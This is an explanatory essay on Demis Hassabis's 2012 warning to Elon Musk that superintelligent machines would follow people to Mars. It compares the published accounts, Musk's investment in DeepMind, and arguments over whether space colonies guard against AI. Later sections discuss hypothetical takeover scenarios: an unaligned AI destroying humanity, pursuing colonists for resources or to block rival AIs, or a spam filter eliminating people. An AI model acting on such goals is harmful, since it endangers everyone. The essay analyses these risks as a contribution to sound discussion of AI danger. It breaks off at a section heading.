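# Demis Hassabis's 2012 warning to Elon Musk about superintelligence, and DeepMind's reasons for building general AI

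## The people, the company and the terms

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in 2010, hoping to build a machine with general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2012 Hassabis visited Elon Musk at the factory of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, near Los Angeles, and told him that a colony on Mars would not protect people from superintelligent machines. Over the next few years DeepMind's founders assured the public that the AI systems of the day posed no such danger. One possible reason for this assurance was that the systems were narrow, meaning that each did only one kind of thing, such as playing a board game. It is unclear how much the founders themselves relied on this reason, because they also spoke of how distant the danger was and of human control.

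### The people

Hassabis, a Londoner, reached master standard at chess at 13 and at 17 co-designed *Theme Park*, a video game that sold several million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he ran his own games company, Elixir Studios. He closed it in 2005 and returned to university to study the brain, partly to find ideas for AI. His doctorate was on the neural mechanisms behind imagination and memory, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a curriculum vitae published by Academia Europaea. His best-known finding was that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, also struggle to imagine new experiences. The journal *Science* listed the work among its ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to his biography from the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London.

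Shane Legg is a machine learning researcher from New Zealand. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was about theoretical models of extremely intelligent machines. A year later he met Hassabis at University College London, where both held research posts in a computational neuroscience unit. Legg is still at DeepMind, where he became chief AGI scientist.

Mustafa Suleyman came from outside science and knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother. He left Oxford at 19, helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. He moved from DeepMind to its parent company, Google, at the end of 2019 and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI division.

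Elon Musk, who grew up in South Africa, made his first fortune from internet companies and used $100 million of it to found SpaceX in 2002. He also runs the electric car maker Tesla. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, he wanted rockets that could reach Mars because he thought a settlement there might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation.

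Peter Thiel, a German-American investor, co-founded the payments company PayPal, which was formed by a merger between his firm and one of Musk's. In 2000, the merged company's board replaced Musk as chief executive with Thiel. Thiel later co-founded Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, and both he and the fund invested in DeepMind.

Several of these people later had a personal interest in how the story of DeepMind's early years was told. Musk helped to start a rival laboratory, and Suleyman now works for a competitor. The fullest biography of Hassabis is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and also spoke to critics and rivals, including Suleyman, whom the book's publicity calls Hassabis's "estranged cofounder".

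### The company

In 2012 DeepMind was two years old, had no products, and was little known outside a small circle of researchers and investors. Its staff were teaching programs to play Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. In December 2013 the company announced its first widely noticed result, a program that learned several of those games from the pixels on the screen. Besides Thiel, its private investors included Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who also advised the company. Because such research costs a great deal before it earns anything, DeepMind still needed somebody much richer to pay for its researchers and their computers.

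Facebook, Musk and Google all tried to buy DeepMind, although it had no product to sell. Google bought it in January 2014 for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million, and the deal included promises of oversight. The website Edge described the purchase as Google's largest in Europe up to that time.

DeepMind became famous under Google's ownership. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis's share was a quarter of the prize (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Demis Hassabis*). For years DeepMind's executives sought more independence from Google. That struggle ended in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain, its other main AI research group,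 into Google DeepMind. Google was trying to speed up its AI work after OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk had helped to found, released the chatbot ChatGPT.

The merged laboratory makes Gemini, Google's family of AI models. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff that Google published. The messages were from Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind, which once had no products, had become what Hassabis called the "AI engine room of Google".

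The same messages announced that Hassabis, chief executive since the company's founding, was giving up day-to-day management. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in its early days, runs the laboratory as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, dates the announcement to 5 August and says it formalised a shift already under way, from management towards strategy for general AI and scientific uses of AI.

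Hassabis told his staff that day, "I've been working towards AGI my whole life". A farewell note from 2026 is weak evidence of what DeepMind set out to do in 2010, and documents from the time are better, because people revise their own histories in hindsight.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Hassabis leaves games for neuroscience |
| 2008 | Legg finishes *Machine Super Intelligence* |
| 2009 | Hassabis and Legg meet in London |
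| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2012 | Hassabis and Musk talk at SpaceX |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | Musk and Sam Altman co-found OpenAI |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain |
| 2026 | Mallaby publishes his biography; Hassabis becomes chair |

### Four terms

**Narrow AI** is a system that can do only one task, or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one but could not play draughts. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them, so a narrow system can be far better than any human at its task.

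**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI, or simply general AI) is a system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a human can. For example, a single program might draft a contract, learn an unfamiliar board game from its rulebook and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a person trained in that task. Legg and another researcher, Ben Goertzel, brought the term into use in the early 2000s, when talking about such machines put a scientist on the fringe of the field. People still disagree about how many tasks a system must manage, and how well, to count as AGI. In August 2026 Hassabis thought it was "close at hand".

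**Superintelligence** is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A superintelligent machine would be better at physics than the best physicists, at planning than the best generals, and at arguing than the best lawyers. AlphaGo does not qualify because it surpasses people only at Go. AGI and superintelligence are different thresholds, since a machine could match people in every domain without surpassing them. People who expect AGI often expect superintelligence to follow, partly because AI research is itself an intellectual task, and a machine that could do it might help to build a better successor.

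An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The standard example is an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, and asteroids were on Musk's list of reasons for going to Mars. Even a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, because the damage would not be permanent. A Mars colony appeals as insurance because if the people on Earth died, others would be left to carry on.

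### The puzzle

Hassabis was himself trying to build the technology he warned Musk about, and he needed investors' money to do it. Isaacson does not describe him asking for any during the visit. But in Isaacson's account, Musk decided that the warning might be right and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what the company was doing.

Hassabis's warning may have been sincere. He could have believed that the technology was dangerous, expected somebody to build it anyway, and concluded that it should be somebody careful. The warning may also have been a sales pitch, since a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity could seem like a valuable investment. Musk's investment fits either reading, and both could be true at once. Musk does not seem to have settled on one himself. According to the publisher's account of Mallaby's book, he has at times regarded Hassabis as an "evil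 genius".

Hassabis was not the only person in this position. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly out of worry about Google's control of the technology, and in 2023 he told Isaacson that he was starting another AI company, xAI, because he needed to focus on making AI safe. Hassabis also kept building AI and warning about it. In 2023, while their laboratory was developing Gemini, he and Legg signed a public statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

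The public reassurance that came in between makes the DeepMind case harder to interpret. If Hassabis thought in 2012 that superintelligent machines might pursue people as far as Mars, then either something about the systems his company was building made them safe for the time being, or the public heard a milder version of his views than Musk did. To tell which, we need to know what Hassabis said to Musk, how reliable the accounts of it are, and whether DeepMind was building narrow systems for their own sake or as steps towards AGI. It also matters whether the narrowness of those systems was ever a good reason for calm.

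## What Hassabis told Musk in 2012, and how it is known

No recording, email or note of the 2012 conversation is known. The evidence for it is a handful of retellings, the earliest from 2017, and a remark Musk made on television in 2014. In all the retellings, Hassabis visited SpaceX, talked there with Musk about dangers to humanity, and treated AI as one of them. The retellings differ on whether Musk already feared AI. Two of them omit the line about machines following people to Mars, which is the part of the story people usually repeat.

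### The published versions

Walter Isaacson gives the fullest account in his biography of Musk, published in September 2023. *Time* magazine ran an extract in its 9 October issue as *The Control Key* (2023). According to Isaacson, Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012 and, in Hassabis's words, "hit it off right away". Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory, where Musk listed, over a conversation in the canteen, the disasters that a settlement on Mars might help humanity to survive. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent, surpass people and perhaps decide to get rid of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

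The *New York Times* published another version on 3 December 2023, in a history of OpenAI. According to Hershman-Jones's *Elon Musk left 'speechless' after one flaw pointed out in Mars plans* (2024), the *Times* reporters had interviewed dozens of insiders. Peter Thiel, who had invested in both men's companies, had organised the conference where they met. In the *Times* account, as quoted by Gizmodo, Musk said that a Mars colony would let people escape "overpopulation and other dangers on Earth". Hassabis replied that the plan would work "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow" and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. Business Insider's *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind after its founder told him that…* (2023) places the exchange just after Musk had shown Hassabis round the building, which is consistent with a talk in the canteen.

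Maureen Dowd, a *New York Times* columnist, had told the story six years earlier, in a 2017 article for *Vanity Fair*. In her version, Hassabis calls building superintelligence the most important project in the world. Musk gives the possibility of rogue AI as one reason for settling Mars, and Hassabis answers that the AI would follow people there. It is unclear who told Dowd this. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk: We Need To Colonize Mars To Escape Robot Apocalypse*, which repeated the story, credited it to Musk. That would make sense in an article about him, but Hassabis could also have been a source.

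In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and two of its leaders in a California court, and his *Complaint* (2024) also describes the meeting, in a short passage that doesn't mention Mars. His lawyers wrote that the two men discussed "the greatest threats facing society" at the factory and that Hassabis stressed the potential dangers of AI. Afterwards, they wrote, Musk became "increasingly concerned" that AI might surpass human intelligence and threaten humanity.

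| Version | Years after the talk | Likely source | What Hassabis says | Musk's part, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowd, 2017 | About 5 | Unclear, perhaps Musk | Superintelligence is the most important project in the world; AI would follow people to Mars | Gives rogue AI as a reason for going to Mars |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | About 11 | Hassabis, whom he quotes, and perhaps Musk | Add AI to the list of threats; machines might decide to get rid of people | Silent for almost a minute; invests $5 million |
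| *New York Times*, December 2023 | About 11 | Unnamed insiders | The Mars plan works only if superintelligent machines do not follow | Speechless; invests soon after |
| *Complaint*, February 2024 | About 12 | Musk's lawyers, drawing partly on press reports | AI could be dangerous to society | Grows more worried and raises the subject with Larry Page of Google |

### Whether Musk already feared AI

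Dowd's and Isaacson's accounts contradict each other on whether Musk had already thought about rogue AI. In Dowd's version, he had, and his answer was Mars. In Isaacson's, AI was not on Musk's list of threats until Hassabis added it, and Musk took most of a minute to absorb the idea.

Musk is also surprised in the *Times* version, but that may not support Isaacson, because it is unclear what surprised him. In Gizmodo's summary, the thought that had not crossed Musk's mind comes right after Hassabis's line about machines following people to Mars. The new idea could have been that AI was dangerous at all, or only that distance would not protect people from it. In the second case, Musk might have worried about AI for years and still have been speechless. Gizmodo seems to assume something like this, since its article opens by describing fear of AI as one of Musk's main reasons for wanting to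 leave Earth.

Hassabis's recollection, as far as Isaacson reports it, favours the version in which the worry came from Hassabis. Isaacson quotes him directly and tells the scene from his side, starting with why he went to the factory. But the quotation stops before the conversation begins, so everything about AI is in Isaacson's words. Isaacson wrote the biography with Musk's cooperation and could have got some of it from him.

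In the 2024 lawsuit, Musk's own lawyers presented his concern as growing out of what Hassabis told him, at a time when Musk had little reason to give Hassabis credit for anything. But the *Complaint* is weak as independent evidence, because the lawyers seem to have worked from Isaacson. Their account of a later argument between Musk and Page, Google's co-founder, repeats Isaacson's phrase "making our species irrelevant or even extinct". Isaacson had used those words to summarise Musk's argument, and the lawyers put them in quotation marks as Musk's speech. They also kept Isaacson's unusual spelling "specist", and for another anecdote about Hassabis they wrote only that "it has been reported". They wrongly described Page in these years as the head of Alphabet, a company that did not exist until 2015. Their phrase "increasingly concerned" also leaves room for some concern before Hassabis's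 warning. Musk presumably had the chance to object to anything in the *Complaint* that he thought was wrong.

Dowd's version has the advantage of being the earliest. She published it about five years after the event, and the others came after eleven or more. If Musk was her source, however, he was already famous for warning about AI when he described the conversation, and he could easily have remembered himself as having worried about it all along. By 2023, Hassabis also had a reason to remember the conversation in a way that favored him, since being the one who warned Musk reflects well on him.

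The two accounts can mostly be reconciled. Hassabis might have described what DeepMind was trying to build and said that it could be dangerous. Musk might have replied that a colony on Mars would be useful insurance against that danger too, then fallen silent when Hassabis pointed out that the machines could also travel there. Dowd would then have been right that Musk offered Mars as a refuge from AI, and Isaacson right that Hassabis was the one who raised the subject of AI. No one has confirmed this reconstruction, but it assumes fewer mistakes by the journalists than rejecting one account entirely. Isaacson's account seems somewhat more likely than Dowd's, mainly because he had access to Hassabis and because Musk has not publicly disputed a scene in which he appears less informed than Hassabis.

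### The remark about Mars

In Isaacson's account, Hassabis says that AI belongs on Musk's list of threats, but not that it would reach Mars. Read literally, that would strengthen the case for SpaceX, because AI would be a fourth disaster that might wipe out everyone on Earth, and so another reason to have people on another planet. AI only counts against the plan if it can get to Mars too, and Isaacson leaves that step out. He may have thought it was obvious, or his source may not have mentioned it.

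The step therefore depends on Dowd and the *Times*, whose wordings differ in strength. In Dowd's version, Hassabis predicts that AI would follow. In the *Times*, he says the plan works as long as the machines stay behind, and someone could accept that condition while thinking it quite likely that they would. He gives no reasons in either version, and both paraphrase him. Gizmodo prints the line in quotation marks, but the words are the reporters', not Hassabis's.

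Musk gave some support to this part of the story long before any of the journalists wrote it down. On 17 June 2014, in an interview with the American business channel CNBC, he talked about the risk of something like the *Terminator* films. When one of the presenters suggested that people could always escape to Mars, he answered that the AI "will chase us there pretty quickly". Newman (2014) reported the exchange for *Time* the next day in *Elon Musk: Don't Bother Running to Mars Because Robots Will Get Us*. This is Musk's earliest known public use of the argument, about two years after the meeting. It is the same point that Dowd and the *Times* attribute to Hassabis, who is supposed to have convinced Musk of it, though Musk could have thought of it himself or heard it from someone else in the meantime.

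The CNBC interview also helps clear up a misreading of Dowd. In 2017 the Daily Caller News Foundation presented escape from AI as one of Musk's current reasons for colonizing Mars, quoting him as saying "One reason we needed to colonize Mars". The past tense suggests that this was Dowd's paraphrase of what Musk had once told Hassabis. The view would contradict what Musk had told CNBC three years earlier if he still held it in 2017, but not if he held it only until Hassabis corrected him.

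### The warning and the ambition

In Dowd's version, Hassabis describes superintelligence, which he is working on, as the most important project in the world, and in the same exchange he says that people could not escape it by going to Mars. The exchange as Dowd reports it shows that he held both views at once, so we don't have to infer this from DeepMind's later history.

Isaacson's version could leave a reader thinking of Hassabis as a worried scientist. It introduces him as the co-founder of a company that wanted computers to "learn how to think like humans", but in the conversation he only adds a danger to Musk's list. In the *Times* version he is looking for an investor, so the same warning begins to look like a clever way to open a pitch. In Dowd's account he is closer to a rival founder who thinks his own project matters more than rockets.

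These differences come mostly from what each writer included, and all three accounts could be accurate. The phrase about the most important project is weak evidence, though, because it appears only in Dowd's account. She wrote it after AlphaGo had made Hassabis famous, when such a boast would have sounded more natural than in 2012. DeepMind's early documents are a better guide to what the company was trying to build.

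### Musk's investment

Isaacson puts the investment at $5 million, a twentieth of what Musk had spent on founding SpaceX. Gizmodo, summarising the *Times*, says he invested "heavily". Musk himself confirmed on CNBC that he had invested.

The date of Musk's investment is less certain. Isaacson writes that Musk invested "promptly" after the talk, and the *Times* also reports that he did so soon afterwards. Isaacson says Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after seeing Hassabis. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Musk boasted to Page about investing in the company. If this was the same conversation, Musk had invested, or at least agreed to, within weeks of seeing Hassabis. As a private British company, DeepMind had to report new shares to Companies House, the public register, so its filings for 2012 and 2013 might show the date and perhaps the size of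 the stake.

Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI company, to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make a return (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk: I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe*). Journalists describe his motive slightly differently. According to Isaacson, he wanted to monitor DeepMind, and according to Business Insider's summary of the *Times*, he wanted to find out more about the technology. Gizmodo goes further, reporting that he hoped to shape AI and control its future.

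This explanation is open to doubt, partly because Musk gave it after Google had bought DeepMind, when any return from the sale was already settled and he had begun to present himself as worried about AI. A small stake also provides much less oversight than the word "monitor" suggests. Its holder might get regular reports and occasional meetings with the founders, but cannot order them to change course. When the CNBC presenters asked what he could do about the dangers he saw, Musk said he did not know.

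His behaviour when Google made its offer, however, fits the explanation fairly well. Musk tried to stop the sale, though an investor who only wanted a profit should have been delighted by a bid from one of the richest companies in the world. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves and spent an hour on a call trying to persuade Hassabis not to sell to Google, according to the *Complaint*. So he seems to have cared who controlled the technology. He may also have wanted to control it himself, and the failed bid fits either that wish or concern for everyone else.

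Musk invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, but his investment may have helped bring about the sale to Google that he opposed. The reviewer of Mallaby's book thinks Musk's boasting to Page possibly played an important part in prompting Google to buy the company.

Hassabis needed money. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Times*, he was seeking Musk's investment when he made the remark about Mars. DeepMind had raised enough to get started in 2010, but its funds became uncomfortably tight over the following years, according to the *Book review*. Thiel, one of its first backers, had stopped putting in more by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, the latter an unusual view at the time. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. Musk was rich, shared an investor with him, and had already shown that he would spend a fortune on protecting humanity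 from unlikely disasters, so Hassabis probably had money in mind when he went to the factory.

The warning could still have been sincere. One test is whether DeepMind's founders said similar things to people who weren't potential investors.

### Records from the time and sworn evidence

No account of the conversation from 2012 or 2013 has surfaced. The CNBC interview confirms the investment and contains the argument about Mars, but it does not describe the meeting. The first known published account appeared about five years after the conversation, and the versions most people have read appeared more than a decade after it.

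Musk's lawsuits have not filled the gap. His lawyers made all the allegations in the 2024 complaint "upon information and belief", a legal formula for things that a party thinks are true without claiming to know them at first hand. That is an odd basis for describing a conversation Musk took part in, but the formula covered the entire document. In any case, a complaint contains allegations, not testimony. Musk later moved the dispute to a federal court, and Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) omits the meeting with Hassabis from the background. Its account of DeepMind starts at the end of 2013, when Musk learned that Google planned to buy the company. The lawyers may have been cutting material that a case about OpenAI did not need.

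The trial began in April 2026 with Musk as the first witness. According to Fortune (2026), he told the court that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes this as an often-told story. Musk also called SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it", which is roughly the idea that Hassabis is supposed to have questioned in 2012.

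No sworn account of the 2012 meeting has come to light, from Musk or anyone else, though one could still be in the transcripts. Hassabis's name came up often in the exhibits, but the emails and messages about him collected in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified…* date from 2016 and later, when OpenAI was competing with DeepMind. PC Gamer reports that Musk's pretrial testimony in September 2025 dealt with hiring people away from Google. The lawyers were arguing over promises made at OpenAI and had little reason to ask what Musk and Hassabis said in a canteen three years before it existed, so the lack of a sworn account is not evidence against the story.

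### How firm each part is

The four accounts make the story look better supported than it is, because they all go back to the two main witnesses, Hassabis and Musk, and so don't confirm it independently. Both men have talked to journalists, and later writers could read earlier accounts.

There is little doubt that the meeting took place or that it concerned the dangers of advanced AI. In every version, including the one that Musk's lawyers put before a court, Hassabis treats advanced AI as a danger while at SpaceX. The investment is equally well established. The evidence for the point about Mars is a little weaker because two versions omit it, but Musk's remark in 2014 makes it hard to believe that Dowd or the *Times* invented it. It is reasonable to accept that Hassabis said something to this effect.

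Whether the danger was news to Musk is much less certain. The $5 million figure and the near-minute of silence come from Isaacson. The *Times* also reports that Musk was speechless, but the length of the silence is probably an estimate. The claim about the most important project in the world depends on Dowd's account.

Hassabis's exact words are probably lost, and so is his tone. The tone matters because a remark about robots chasing people to Mars could be a grave warning or a joke between two ambitious men who had just met. Documents might still turn up that show when Musk paid for his shares or whether Hassabis asked him for money that day, but they would be less useful for judging how worried Hassabis was when he said it.

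## Why Mars would be no refuge from superintelligence

No account of the conversation gives Hassabis's reasons for thinking that machines would follow people to Mars. The argument behind the remark was probably something like this:

1. Machines could come to surpass humans in general ability.
2. Such machines might act against human survival.
3. A machine that could destroy everyone on Earth by outthinking them could also reach Mars.
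4. So a settlement on Mars protects humanity much less against this danger than against an asteroid.

The conclusion is only a comparison. Musk could have accepted every step and still wanted to settle Mars because of asteroids.

### When a second planet helps

The usual case for a colony appears in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper about looking for alien civilisations. A self-supporting colony can act as a "lifeboat" whose people return to repopulate the Earth. A single one would protect the species from a war confined to one planet, climate change, and an asteroid or comet.

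Settling other planets makes humanity safer from disasters that strike each planet independently, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Precipice* (2020). An asteroid that hits Earth, for example, does not make Mars any more likely to be hit. Ord thinks the risks from war, disease and tyranny are only partly independent, since trouble on one planet makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. The risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, is hardly independent at all, and he expects that if such an AI ruined one planet it would probably ruin them all.

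The chance of losing both planets is the chance of losing Earth multiplied by the chance of losing Mars if Earth is lost. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Danger | Chance of ending life on Earth | Chance that Mars then goes too | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids that strike each planet independently | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| A hostile machine that follows nine times in ten | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
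| A hostile machine that follows half the time | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Without a colony, asteroids and superintelligence would each have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A Mars colony would cut the risk from asteroids to 0.01%, but the risk from superintelligence only to 0.9%, because a superintelligence would usually follow people to Mars.

The chance of an asteroid catastrophe is far below 1%. Bostrom (2002) writes in *Existential Risks* that a body more than a kilometre across hits Earth about once every half a million years, and that it would probably take one three to ten kilometres across to cause human extinction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and about one in ten from unaligned AI. The AI figure is an educated guess, but if it is even roughly right, a Mars colony would remove most of the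 asteroid risk while leaving most of the much larger risk from AI.

The hundredfold improvement also depends on survivors resettling the lost planet. Suppose each planet has a 1% chance of disaster per century. Humanity would last 100 centuries on average with one planet. With two, it would last about 150 centuries if survivors never resettled the lost planet, and about 10,000 if they always did so before the next century began. Survivors on Mars could eventually return to Earth after an asteroid strike, but they might not be able to return after a hostile machine had taken it, because the machine might still be there.

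A colony must also be able to survive without Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out that putting colonies on Mars would not in itself give this protection, because they would depend on supplies from home. Until a colony can supply itself, almost anything that ends civilisation on Earth, including an asteroid, would end the colony too. A hostile AI would not need to go to Mars, because the colonists would starve without those supplies. Musk's own forecasts leave little time to make a colony self-sufficient. In July 2026 he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). A self-sufficient city on Mars by then seems very unlikely.

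### Whether machines would turn on people

The classic argument that machines could surpass people comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

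The argument about Mars depends on a machine becoming able to defeat humanity, which would take less than improving without limit. The argument could therefore hold even if the intelligence explosion slowed down, as it might if each improvement were harder to find than the one before.

Superintelligent machines that don't meet Good's condition of docility might act against human survival. In 2002, Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, explained that this could happen without malice if people gave a superintelligence the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways intelligent life from Earth might end, though he offered the ranking mainly as a starting point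 for discussion.

The argument depends almost entirely on this claim. A machine that had already outwitted and killed everyone on Earth would need little more to deal with a small colony on Mars. Someone who expects people to keep such machines under control can still agree that the machines could fly to Mars. The remark about Mars gives people who already believe that AI is dangerous a reason to think they can't escape it by moving, but it isn't evidence of the danger. It should therefore have mattered most to Musk if he was already counting on Mars as an escape from AI, as in Dowd's account.

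### Whether a machine would follow

A superintelligent machine could probably reach Mars without much difficulty, since it would need no food or air on the journey. A Martian settlement would be much easier to destroy than humanity on Earth, because its people would die if their equipment failed. *Could humanity be saved by sending people to other planets*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the same point. The machine might not even need a spacecraft, because the settlers would rely on computers to stay alive, and a radio signal could carry hostile software to them within minutes.

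The best reply is that a signal does no harm unless somebody receives it. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay from the same community, argues that some settlers would leave Earth to escape its civilisation and would cut off contact. Its author imagines ten settlements around the solar system, a few of which refuse all messages and perhaps use their own superintelligent systems to enforce the ban. Others might give up modern technology. The author admits that these controls would probably be imperfect.

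This is more convincing for distant colonies than for Mars. People on Mars could not give up modern technology, because they would need machines to make their air. Silence would not stop a physical attack either. In the comments under the essay, its author suggested that defenders who could detect an attack might have the advantage because the attacker would have to travel so far. One commenter doubted that distance would help much, since a present-day spacecraft can reach even Pluto in ten years. Early warning might be enough against an enemy of similar ability, but in this scenario the superintelligence has already defeated all of Earth.

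It is harder to explain why an AI would go after colonists on Mars. The same commenter compared an isolated colony to the Sentinelese, a small people on an island in the Indian Ocean who reject contact with outsiders. An AI might have no particular reason to kill them, but if it wanted every available resource for computing, it would have a reason to take their island, and Mars too. It might also act to stop the colonists from building a rival AI.

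Musk's favourite example in 2014 was a self-improving spam filter that decides to get rid of spam by getting rid of people, according to Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. People on Mars can also send spam, so this filter, too, would have a reason to get rid of them.

The colony could still survive in some cases. The machine's goals might concern only Earth, or give so little weight to the distant future that it would ignore a possible threat from Mars. An AI short of superintelligence might help start a nuclear war or spread an engineered virus, then break down with nobody left to maintain it. Mars would then be nearly as useful as it is against an ordinary war. The forum post on sending people to other planets also considers whether engineers might learn to control AI well enough to keep it off Mars but not out of Australia. Its author thinks this extremely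 unlikely.

Musk left room for such cases in October 2014, when he was more careful than he had been on CNBC that June. At a conference, he told Isaacson, his future biographer, that it was "more likely than not" that an apocalypse "may follow people from Earth", as Weiss reported. Taken literally, this allows almost an even chance that the colony would be left alone. The table shows that a machine that follows half the time leaves half the original risk, which would be a large benefit. But Musk was speaking off the cuff, and it would be a mistake to treat the phrase as an estimate.

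Some writers are more hopeful about other planets than Musk was. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) argues that the threat from AI is less severe once people and AI no longer share one limited space. People could even test advanced AI on separate planets without risking everyone. This assumes that a dangerous system would stay on the planet where it was tested, which is the point in dispute. The paper also concedes that AI is advancing much faster than space travel, so the test sites would probably come too late.

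Another commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* argued that more settlements could even increase the risk, because any of them might build the machine that destroys the rest. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Earth and Mars each have a 1% chance of building a hostile machine, and that such a machine has a 90% chance of reaching the other planet. The chance of losing both planets is then about 1.8%, almost twice the 1% risk with no colony. This assumes that the colony runs an AI project that would not otherwise have existed, and a few thousand people struggling to grow food might never start one.

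*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but says that spreading out would still give people a better chance of surviving and more time to respond. It adds that a colony would be valuable as protection against disasters confined to one world, even if it did nothing about those that affect both. Both points seem right, and the second is a good reason to keep Mars on a list of precautions, but it doesn't do much to answer Hassabis, whose point was about AI.

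### The idea before and after 2012

Twelve years before Hassabis's warning, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, questioned whether people could escape dangerous technology by leaving Earth. Writing in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, he worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and discussed the suggestion that humanity should colonise the galaxy to get away from them. Joy thought that people might take their problems along, or find later "that they have followed us". Hassabis reportedly made a very similar point, though Joy was writing about the stars and about several technologies.

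Bostrom's example of the giant calculator, published two years later, implies that Mars would be no refuge, because building the calculator would use up the whole solar system. He did not present the example as an objection to space colonies, but none of the six headings for his recommendations concerns settling other planets. The headings include more research, international cooperation and trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

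The idea appeared even earlier in science fiction. Fred Saberhagen's stories of the 1960s featured "berserkers", machines that roam the galaxy exterminating life. The 2014 astronomy paper argues that by the time berserkers crossed the galaxy, the colonies on the far side would have had millions of years to improve their technology. This argument is weaker if the machines can improve themselves on the way, and it doesn't apply to Mars, which a spacecraft can reach in months.

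Statements from before 2012 that apply the argument specifically to a Mars colony are harder to find. Someone probably made one, since people had been discussing both superintelligence and space settlement online for years. Hassabis's contribution was probably to raise a known idea with the person whose plans it affected most.

It was not obvious to everyone that Mars would be no refuge from superintelligence. Stephen Hawking, according to an article in The Economist that Practical Ethics quotes, listed a malevolent AI with a supervirus and nuclear war among the threats to a species confined to one planet. Ord later distinguished between these dangers, concluding that settling other planets would remove the risks that strike one world at a time, but that people would still have to deal with the others directly.

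Peter Thiel has since extended the argument to politics. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, quoted by UnHerd (2025), he said that Musk had seen Mars as a political alternative to Earth until 2024, when he came to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow him there. Thiel traced this to Hassabis's remark, although Musk had been repeating the point about AI in public since 2014. The political version is plausible while a colony needs supplies and money from Earth. Once it doesn't, the argument is weaker for governments than for superintelligence, because a government would have to keep paying people to enforce its rules on another planet, and they might change sides.

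## Other early warnings from DeepMind's founders

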